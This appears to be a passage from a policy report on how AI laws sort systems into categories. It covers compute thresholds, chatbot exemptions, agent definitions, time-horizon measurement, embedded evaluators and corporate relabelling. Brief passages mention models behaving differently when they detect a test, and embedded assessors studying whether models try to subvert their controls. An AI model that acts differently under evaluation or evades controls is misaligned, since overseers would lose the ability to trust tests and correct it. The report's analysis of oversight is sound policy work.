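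The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rejected a list of tasks as impractical and set an indicative test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It chose training computation because this combines the size of a model and the amount of its data in one number. By the usual approximation, a model with one billion parameters reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens:

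6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³

An earlier draft set the threshold at 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it because its examples of smaller models came from universities and non-profits, and it thought the law should not cover such models.

The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. A large model that can do only a narrow set of tasks well is not general-purpose, and a smaller model that can do many is. The guidelines give these examples of narrow models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold:

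| What the model does | Does the indicative test point to general-purpose? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes |
| Reads text aloud | Yes |
| Writes music with lyrics | Yes |
| Sharpens or repairs images | Yes |
| Plays chess or video games | No |
| Models the weather | No |

None of them counts as general-purpose if it is competent only at its own kind of task. The image-repair example is odd, because the test covers images generated from text and an image-repair model need not take any text. More importantly, the first four examples show that computation and output type do not determine whether a model is general-purpose. They identify the providers who should look more closely. The classification depends on capability, for which the Commission has not yet set a measure, though it says it may use benchmarks in future.

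Experts don't agree on which models are general, either. The Future of Life Institute lists image generators as lacking strong generality, while the European Commission says that models generating images from text can be general-purpose. The institute counts MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and dozens of video games, as strongly general, but the Commission's game-playing example suggests that the program would be too narrow for the EU's category.

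The EU test is fairly stable when someone modifies a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training computation. This spares thousands of small firms from those duties. But a company could turn a chat model into a capable agent with far less computation, so the threshold would not cover one of the changes that matter most for risk.

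### Exclusions for limited chatbots in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give adaptive, humanlike answers and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It then exempts limited products. The law firm ZwillGen points out that developers do not have to intend a chatbot to meet social needs, so a general chatbot that users can prompt to act like a friend is probably covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that New York's 2025 law is slightly narrower because its definition refers to remembering a user's history and starting conversations unprompted.

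California excludes three kinds of product, each on a different basis:

- Bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance are exempt because of their use.
- A bot inside a video game is exempt because of its limits. It must keep to the game and be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
- A stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, is exempt partly because of the type of device. It must also not sustain a relationship or be likely to provoke an emotional response.

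The video-game exclusion gives the strongest incentive to change a design. To qualify, a studio has to stop a game character from discussing a player's depression, which an inspector can test by chatting with the character. Telling players that the character is only for entertainment isn't enough. The customer-service exclusion requires fewer design changes. A shop could use an unrestricted general model and remain exempt as long as the bot was really used only for customer service, even if a lonely customer could draw it into a long personal conversation.

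These exclusions now matter more because Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the 2025 definition but adds much heavier duties. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and submit to independent audits. A definition written mainly for disclosure and suicide-prevention rules will therefore determine who must be audited. The new law also exempts organisations that offer a chatbot only to their staff, and universities and colleges that offer one only for education. The same chatbot can be exempt in an office and regulated on a teenager's phone, so its legal status can reflect the risk to children without any change in its design.

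### Classifying the email assistant

Suppose a law imposes lighter duties on any system that is not an agent. Which of the three email assistants qualify would depend on how the law defines "agent".

| A system is an agent if... | Drafting | Sending | Negotiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| its provider offers it for independent work (stated purpose) | No | Depends on the sales material | Depends on the sales material |
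| a model repeatedly chooses the next step (architecture) | No | No | Yes |
| its model could negotiate if it had access to email (capability) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| it can send messages without approval (permissions) | No | Yes | Yes |
| it meets the July version of SB 1106 | No | Probably not | Yes |

The approaches differ most clearly on the sending version. The architectural definition doesn't cover it, because an ordinary script can pass each incoming message to the model and send the answer, without the model choosing what to do next. SB 1106 probably doesn't cover it either, since answering one routine message hardly requires breaking a goal into tasks. Yet the sending version can email a confidential price list to the wrong person before anyone notices, and only the permissions definition reliably covers it for that reason.

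The architectural definition can also cover products it shouldn't. If the drafting version searched old messages, then wrote, checked and revised a reply before showing it to the user, the model would be choosing its own steps. The assistant would then count as an agent, even though the user would still send every message.

Under the capability definition, the company gains nothing by selling only the drafting version, because all three versions use the same model. That definition would make sense if the main danger were that customers could connect the model to their own mail software, but it would remove any reason to keep a person in control.

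An assistant with a much harder task can have a lower level of autonomy. The sending version is at Level 4 if it handles routine mail alone and asks for approval only before important messages, while the negotiating version is at Level 3 if it consults the user about each offer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably rate the negotiating version higher for goal complexity, but their efficacy scale does not fit email well. It distinguishes settings where a person has to carry out the system's suggestions from physical settings where the system moves objects, and an assistant that emails a binding acceptance fits neither description.

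The existing EU categories would not distinguish between the three versions. Ordinary business email is not a listed high-risk use, so the negotiating version would stay outside that category even if it could spend large sums. If the company offered the drafting version for evaluating job applicants, that version would probably be high-risk, even though it never sends anything. The underlying model would be general-purpose in all three versions.

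Permissions are the best starting point for a law meant to favour tools, because basing the rules on them rewards developers for leaving consequential actions to people. The law would have to count every action the product's settings allow, not just those enabled by default. Otherwise, a company could ship a product that can send messages automatically with that feature switched off, and let every customer turn it on. The law would also need a capability limit for models that are dangerous even when they only give advice, such as expert virology systems.

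## Checking that an AI system stays in its category

A law based on permissions would put the drafting version of the email assistant in the lighter category, since the user sends every message. An authority would still have to confirm that the product works that way, and that it still does after a year of updates. The authority could read the developer's documents, inspect permission settings, study usage logs, test the system's capabilities or place its own staff inside the company.

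### What developers disclose

Documents are the easiest kind of evidence to check, but developers of agents publish few useful ones. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no public information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself, not just the model it runs on.

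Staufer and colleagues used public material and did not test the agents, so a blank entry does not mean a developer did no safety work. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. An authority with legal powers could require companies to disclose more. But even complete documents describe the product as the developer intended it. One product can also span several levels of autonomy. In an ordinary chat, the user makes every decision, while the same assistant's "deep research" mode may work through a long task unsupervised.

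### Permission settings and logs

An inspector can check some permissions directly. If the drafting assistant has no password or other credential for sending mail, it cannot send any, whatever text the model produces. If the only safeguard is a written instruction to ask the user first, the restriction depends on the model following it. If an agent seeks approval only for important actions, the restriction also depends on the agent recognising which actions those are. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats this as an unsolved design problem.

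A customer's settings can also differ from the developer's. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build their own agents, which need approval for actions by default. But an agent that starts automatically, for instance when someone changes a customer record, can run without approval. Staufer and colleagues rate Breeze at Levels 1 to 3 while a customer is designing an agent and at Level 5 once the agent is running. An inspector who visited only HubSpot could miss the Level 5 operation.

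Logs, if they exist, show what a system did after it was sold. Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions, while 12 either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. A record of approvals doesn't show whether anybody read what they approved, though the timing can help. A clerk who approves 300 emails at two seconds each probably isn't reading them. An email assistant's logs also contain private correspondence, so a law would have to specify who may read them and when.

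### How METR measures a time horizon

An authority also needs to test a model's capability, because settings and logs don't show what the model could do with different settings. The best-known capability measure for agents is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at the AI evaluation non-profit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

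METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on expert estimates. It then puts the model in a scaffold, a wrapper that supplies tools and manages each step, and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that can be written as

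P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A time horizon measures how hard a task a model can do, not how autonomously it works. METR stresses that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. All three email assistants run on the same model, so they would have the same horizon in the same scaffold, although only one of them leaves every message to the user. Time horizons are therefore more useful for checking a limit on capability than for checking a claim about supervision.

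They also don't help much in showing whether a model is narrow. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. A narrow model should show an even larger gap, with a long horizon in its own field and almost none elsewhere. To confirm that, an authority would have to test the model in all the other fields and without the developer's instructions, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything except cooking may be a general model with a one-line instruction to refuse other topics.

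### Why capability is getting harder to measure

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

METR needed new tasks because the leading models could already do most of the old ones. The models failed so few tasks that the estimates became very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the legal threshold had been eight hours, an authority could not have said with confidence whether the model was above it.

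Longer tasks help, but they are expensive. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work before anybody tested a model. Tasks with answers that a computer can check are also the easiest for AI companies to train on, so models may do better on them than on ordinary work.

METR has begun to include tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models improved on tasks that are hard to score. A regulator could use such tasks, but a system's classification would depend partly on the scorers' opinions.

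Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the published horizons greatly overstate what models can do in practice. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of such a gap can come from differences in the tasks, even if both measurements are right. But if a law relied on such a measure, the choice of tasks could decide whether a product gets lighter duties.

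### A fixed threshold after two years

Suppose that in December 2026 a legislator reserves lighter duties for models with a horizon below 100 hours, nearly four times the best public result. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, over two years they will grow by a factor of

2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100

The leading model would cross the limit after about seven months. After two years, it would have a horizon of about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work. A model just below the limit, which would have been the best in the world when the law passed, would by then have a horizon about 27 times shorter than the leader's. Customers would presumably pay far more for the leader, so a difference in regulatory burden large enough to influence developers in 2026 might no longer be enough.

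The legislator could instead define the lighter category as any model with a horizon below a tenth of the current best. That would keep the category attractive, but the horizon it allowed would also grow about a hundredfold in two years. The choice between the two rules depends on whether the legislator wants to cap what lightly regulated models can do or to steer developers away from the frontier.

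Two years is a long time to extrapolate. In January, METR (2026) estimated doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 196 days for the whole period since 2019. At those rates, growth over two years would be about 48-fold and 13-fold, respectively. Even the slower rate exceeds the improvement in computing efficiency that Aguirre expected to erode his caps, which is about sixfold over two years.

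METR's time horizon trend is much more certain than the horizon measured for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that is a little over four months of progress. Forecasters can tolerate an error of that size, but it is too large for a developer whose product is near the legal line.

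A hundredfold rise in a model's time horizon does not mean a hundredfold rise in danger. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agency that adjusts a threshold therefore needs evidence of what models can do at each task length, and cannot just multiply the old number.

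### When a customer turns a model into an agent

Models can behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. An authority can disqualify a product that acts without permission in a test before sale, but a good result is only weak evidence that the product will ask for permission in ordinary use. The authority would therefore have to repeat its checks after the sale, preferably on real work.

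The product may also have changed by then. A customer can buy access to a model that only answers questions and connect it to a program called a wrapper, as hobbyists did with GPT-4. The wrapper gives the model a goal and a list of tools, runs the tool the model selects, and returns the result so that the model can choose the next step. A file of notes from earlier sessions serves as memory. With a wrapper, the model behind the drafting assistant could negotiate with suppliers without its developer changing anything.

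Under Article 25 of the AI Act, responsibility for such a change depends on what the customer uses the system for. If an employer connects the drafting assistant to its recruitment inbox and has it rank applicants, the employer has given the system a high-risk purpose and becomes its provider. The original provider no longer has a provider's responsibilities for that version, but it must still supply the necessary information and technical access unless it had clearly prohibited changing its system into a high-risk one. This exception gives software companies a good reason to prohibit such changes in their terms.

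A customer also becomes the provider by substantially modifying a system that is already high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it when assessing the system, and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Letting a recruitment tool send rejections by itself could qualify if the original provider had assessed it only as an aid to a recruiter.

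Greater autonomy does not trigger high-risk duties if the use stays outside the high-risk list. A customer that builds an agent to negotiate with suppliers takes on none of these duties, however much money the agent can spend. A law that favoured tools would need its own version of Article 25, so that whoever adds the permission that moves a system out of the lighter category takes on the heavier duties. But this person often knows least about the model. Staufer and colleagues point out that a platform such as HubSpot cannot foresee every use of the agents its customers build, while the customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

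### Autonomy certificates and registration

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose autonomy certificates, which would deal with some of these changes because a new tool or environment would invalidate a certificate. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent operates at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would test the agent privately before granting the certificate. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. Renewal could be quicker after minor changes.

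*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests finding an agent's level by first letting it attempt tasks with no help. If it reaches a set success rate, it is at Level 5. Otherwise a person gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent succeeds. This works for a competent agent that is built to stop and ask. But an incompetent agent that never asks would also fail the first round, and might get a lower level because it needs more help. Since the paper defines autonomy by how an agent is designed to operate, the tester should also record whether the agent stopped when nobody approved its actions.

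Certificates could be expensive to maintain for products that change every few weeks. The companies that issue them would also have to compete for developers' business, much as some national authorities competed for manufacturers under the old European system for approving cars.

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal to ban long-term planning agents, suggests a lighter procedure in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models would register them with a government agency and disclose the computing power and data used in training, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. The information would be confidential, and a model would not have to meet any standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties for failing to check that a model was registered, so a government could halt its use by suspending the registration. The software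 might have to check a model's status each time someone used it, which would be harder for models that companies download and run themselves.

Hadfield also proposes registering and identifying autonomous agents. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable technical details that a website could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could confirm where they came from. If registered agents had to sign their requests, websites could report an agent that acted outside its category. An authority could use the registry, like the EU's register of exempted systems, to find out whom to ask, but registration would not prove that a classification was right.

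### Assessors inside the companies

The testing organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using the model internally. Much also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can examine only if the company lets them in.

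Two companies have started to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

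Assessors with this kind of access could check a claimed category much better than an inspector who has only the company's marketing material. They could compare the documents with the code, see which permissions the software enforces, and check again after an update. However, none of the current arrangements is meant for checking categories, and the companies control the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, though he considers the assessors credible.

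Confidentiality also limits what the public can learn. METR published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was still allowed to disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Apollo Research has a similar right to describe the limits of its work at OpenAI.

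Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors get their authority from the law. A statute could give AI assessors legal authority too, by letting a regulator choose them, guarantee their access and see the unredacted evidence.

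Such a law might need to cover only a few companies at first. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so assessors at three developers could examine the models behind most of the market. But they would not see which tools and permissions each customer had added.

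## Relabelling: claiming the lighter category without a safer design

Relabelling can be legal. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and lists ways companies might do this under the EU AI Act. Most of the list is hypothetical, because companies have had little time to respond to the Act. Disputes over credit scores, hiring software and driver assistance offer better evidence.

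### A human decision-maker on paper

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person also gets the right to an explanation at issue in the Dun & Bradstreet case. If the company puts an employee between the software's output and the final decision, it can argue that the decision is not solely automated and that Article 22 does not apply.

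SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument. It scores people on how likely they are to repay and passes the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have owed the woman it scored an explanation, because it would not have made a decision. The lender could not have given her one either, because it did not know how the score worked.

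Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depended on a German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. A lender that often departs from the score may therefore fall outside the ruling, but the Court did not say how often it must do so. The rate of agreement is also an imperfect test, because a loan officer who agrees with 98% of scores may be approving them unread or may have checked each one and found it reasonable. An inspector could find out which by inserting some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many the officer catches.

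Yew and colleagues expect some companies to try a "human veneer" under the AI Act too, by arguing that software whose advice a person can ignore is not autonomous enough to be an AI system. This argument seems weak because the Act's definition includes systems that only make recommendations.

### Employers who decide whether a hiring law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, regulates software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, the results are public and candidates have received notice, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion,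 or letting it overrule other conclusions.

Suppose an employer uses software to rank 500 applicants, and its recruiters interview the top 20. The employer can say that the recruiters give the ranking no more weight than experience or education. If that is true, the employer needs no audit and does not have to tell anyone how it reached this conclusion. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over coverage "unfettered".

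For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found published audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. An employer without an audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law did not cover its software, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the study does not give a rate of violations.

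Nearly all the audits that did appear reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Employers with worse results may have used their discretion to conclude that the law did not apply to them, or most of the tools may have been fair.

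In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. An employer that wrongly exempts itself from the law does neither, so the city was especially unlikely to catch it.

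### Tesla's Level 2 classification

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road the whole time. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no one to take over within its limits, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates Levels 3 to 5 as autonomous vehicles but not Level 2, according to Land Line.

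Tesla sold a feature called Full Self-Driving but told the California DMV that it was Level 2. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had publicly predicted Level 5 by the end of 2021. In a call that March, according to records the California DMV (2021) released, a Tesla representative said this prediction did not match "engineering reality" and that a higher level would require 1 or 2 million miles per driver intervention. At the time, 824 cars were testing the feature on city streets, and they had driven about 153,000 miles in total. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that Tesla had already written that the feature would remain Level 2 even after its full release.

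The DMV accepted this classification, which spared Tesla several duties. Government Technology describes the exemption as "definitional parsing". Waymo and other companies testing autonomous cars had to use professionally trained drivers, report every crash and record each "disengagement", when the system failed or a person had to intervene. These reports are public. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

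Tesla's cars did need constant supervision, as the company said, but so did the other companies' test cars. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (Smith, 2021), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes what a system can safely do now from what its developer hopes it will do. He argues that California's testing rules must depend on the developer's aim, because otherwise no car with a safety driver would need a testing permit. The name "Full Self-Driving" was evidence of Tesla's aim, and the word "beta" showed that development was still under way. The DMV began reconsidering the exemption in early 2022, after pressure from a state senator.

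In December 2025, the DMV eventually ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in Tesla's marketing were misleading, adopting an administrative law judge's findings. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided the suspension. It had already added the word "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving". Tesla has sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

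This case made Tesla's marketing match the lighter category but did not move its cars into the heavier one. The names were misleading because the cars could not drive themselves, which was also why Tesla said it did not need a permit.

Private lawsuits have had mixed results. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a Florida intersection at about 62 miles per hour while its driver reached for his phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla's appeal is pending. In September Tesla settled a lawsuit over another fatal Autopilot crash, involving a fire truck, before it reached a jury (Lambert,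 2026).

In October a federal appeals court threw out an order that let thousands of Californians bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, because the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the disputed claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

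### Open-source claims under the AI Act

*MusGO* (2025) notes that the AI Act exempts general-purpose models with a free and open-source licence from two duties in Article 53. Their developers need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build on the model. The developers' other duties remain, and the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. Legislators created the exemption to encourage research and innovation, so it does not depend on open models being safer.

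Some companies call a model open while withholding what others would need to examine or reuse it, a practice known as open-washing. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) graded more than 45 systems on 14 dimensions, including training data, documentation and licensing, and found that many were "open weight" at best. The developers of these systems had released the numbers that make up the trained model but disclosed little about the data behind it.

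A model could do badly on the 14 dimensions and still legitimately qualify for the exemption. The exemption requires public weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets others use, modify and share the model, but it does not require the training data itself. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models rule out licences that allow only research or restrict companies above a certain number of users. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but they probably do not qualify because their licences require the largest companies to get separate permission.

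It is also hard to know how many developers use the label to get the exemption. The European Open Source AI Index, which continues the grading, has accused Google of open-washing its language model BERT in 2018, years before the AI Act. Developers had other reasons to call their models open, such as attracting users. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that secrecy is not technically necessary, since the Allen Institute for AI has released powerful, fully open models.

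Liesenfeld and Dingemanse would replace the yes-or-no definition with a graded one. In the forum discussion *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, they warn that a licence definition gives corporate lobbyists a "single pressure point". With grades, a developer would gain less from barely meeting one condition, but regulators would have to decide how much weight to give each dimension.

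### Which remedies have worked?

Judging systems by substance rather than form worked in the SCHUFA case, because the Court looked at what lenders did with the scores. The Commission takes the same approach to companies that split a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. This approach requires evidence of how people use a product, which New York's inspectors mostly lacked.

Marketing evidence is easier to collect, and in California it was enough to prove that Tesla's product names were misleading. But a company can respond by changing only its advertising. Enforcement is also weaker when the agency delays. Tesla argued that it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval", since the agency had known about the names for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). The judge still ruled against Tesla, but a company has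 less room for this defence if the agency objects early.

Companies can avoid a rule by saying nothing about whether it covers them, and this is harder when they bear the burden of proof. The GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully, and the EPA's reduced-risk pesticide programme also puts the burden on the manufacturer. Under New York City's Local Law 144, however, the city has to discover that an employer uses a covered tool. It could instead require every employer with hiring software to file its reasons for believing that the law does not apply.

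Public registration has a weaker record. New York City keeps an inventory of the algorithms its agencies use, but state auditors criticised the city for relying on those agencies to report them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The EU register has a similar gap, which lets some relabellers avoid it. A provider must register if it claims the Article 6(3) exemption, but not if it decides its system was never on the high-risk list.

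Relabelling is profitable whenever it costs less than an honest redesign, so penalties should grow with the amount a company stands to gain. The suspension threatened in California met this standard, because a month without sales costs a large carmaker more than a small one. Tesla complied before the deadline. Local Law 144 caps fines at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so the fines could add up, but only if the city finds the violation.

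A company can be held liable whatever category its product is in. The Florida jury found Tesla liable even though its system was classified as Level 2. However, the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and harms that people never notice, such as those from biased hiring software, may never reach a court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. They want the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Their objection is more to the size of the award than to the principle that liability should not depend on a product's label.

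Regulators can also revise the line between categories on a schedule. The EU's stepwise correction of plug-in hybrid ratings is the best example so far. The California DMV's regulations cited an old edition of the SAE standard. Smith points out that under later editions, a feature does not count as driver assistance "simply because on-road testing requires" supervision. The DMV's *Article 3.8 Express Terms* (2025), a draft rule, cites the 2021 edition "as may be revised". That wording would keep the definition current but let a private standards body change the reach of a public law.

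### When strict rules deter honest redesign

A company that really changes its product can still look like one that changed only the label. Let q be the chance that an authority makes this mistake and imposes the penalty F. Redesign then pays better than compliance only if

V_A − V_B + K + qF < C_H − C_L

In the earlier example, the full cost of redesign was €200,000, the burden difference was €280,000 and the penalty was €5 million. Redesigning would therefore save the company €80,000, but a q of only 1.6% would add an expected penalty of the same amount. If q were higher, the company would keep the riskier design and accept the heavier duties.

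The risk of a mistake also changes the comparison with relabelling. Redesign is the better choice only if

200,000 + 5,000,000q < 10,000 + 5,000,000p

so p, the chance of catching a relabelled product, has to exceed q by 3.8 percentage points. An authority that becomes more suspicious of everyone raises both chances and may not improve the incentive at all. It has to get better at telling the two kinds of company apart.

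Some strict rules would discourage changes that regulators want. If California treated every supervised car as autonomous, carmakers would have less reason to require an attentive driver. If the AI Act's exemption required public training data, a developer that could not legally share its data might withhold its weights too. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online community that runs openly released models, found that users valued partly open releases for what they could do with them, whether or not the models met a formal definition of openness.

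Lower penalties for honest mistakes would reduce this problem. If an authority rejected a redesigned product but only required the company to meet the heavier duties, the mistake would cost €280,000 instead of €5 million, and redesign would remain worthwhile until q reached about 29%. The AI Act comes close to this, since it first gives the provider a chance to correct an honest mistake. An agency could also rule on a design before the company builds it, which would take more staff time but leave an honest developer with little to fear from a later inspection.
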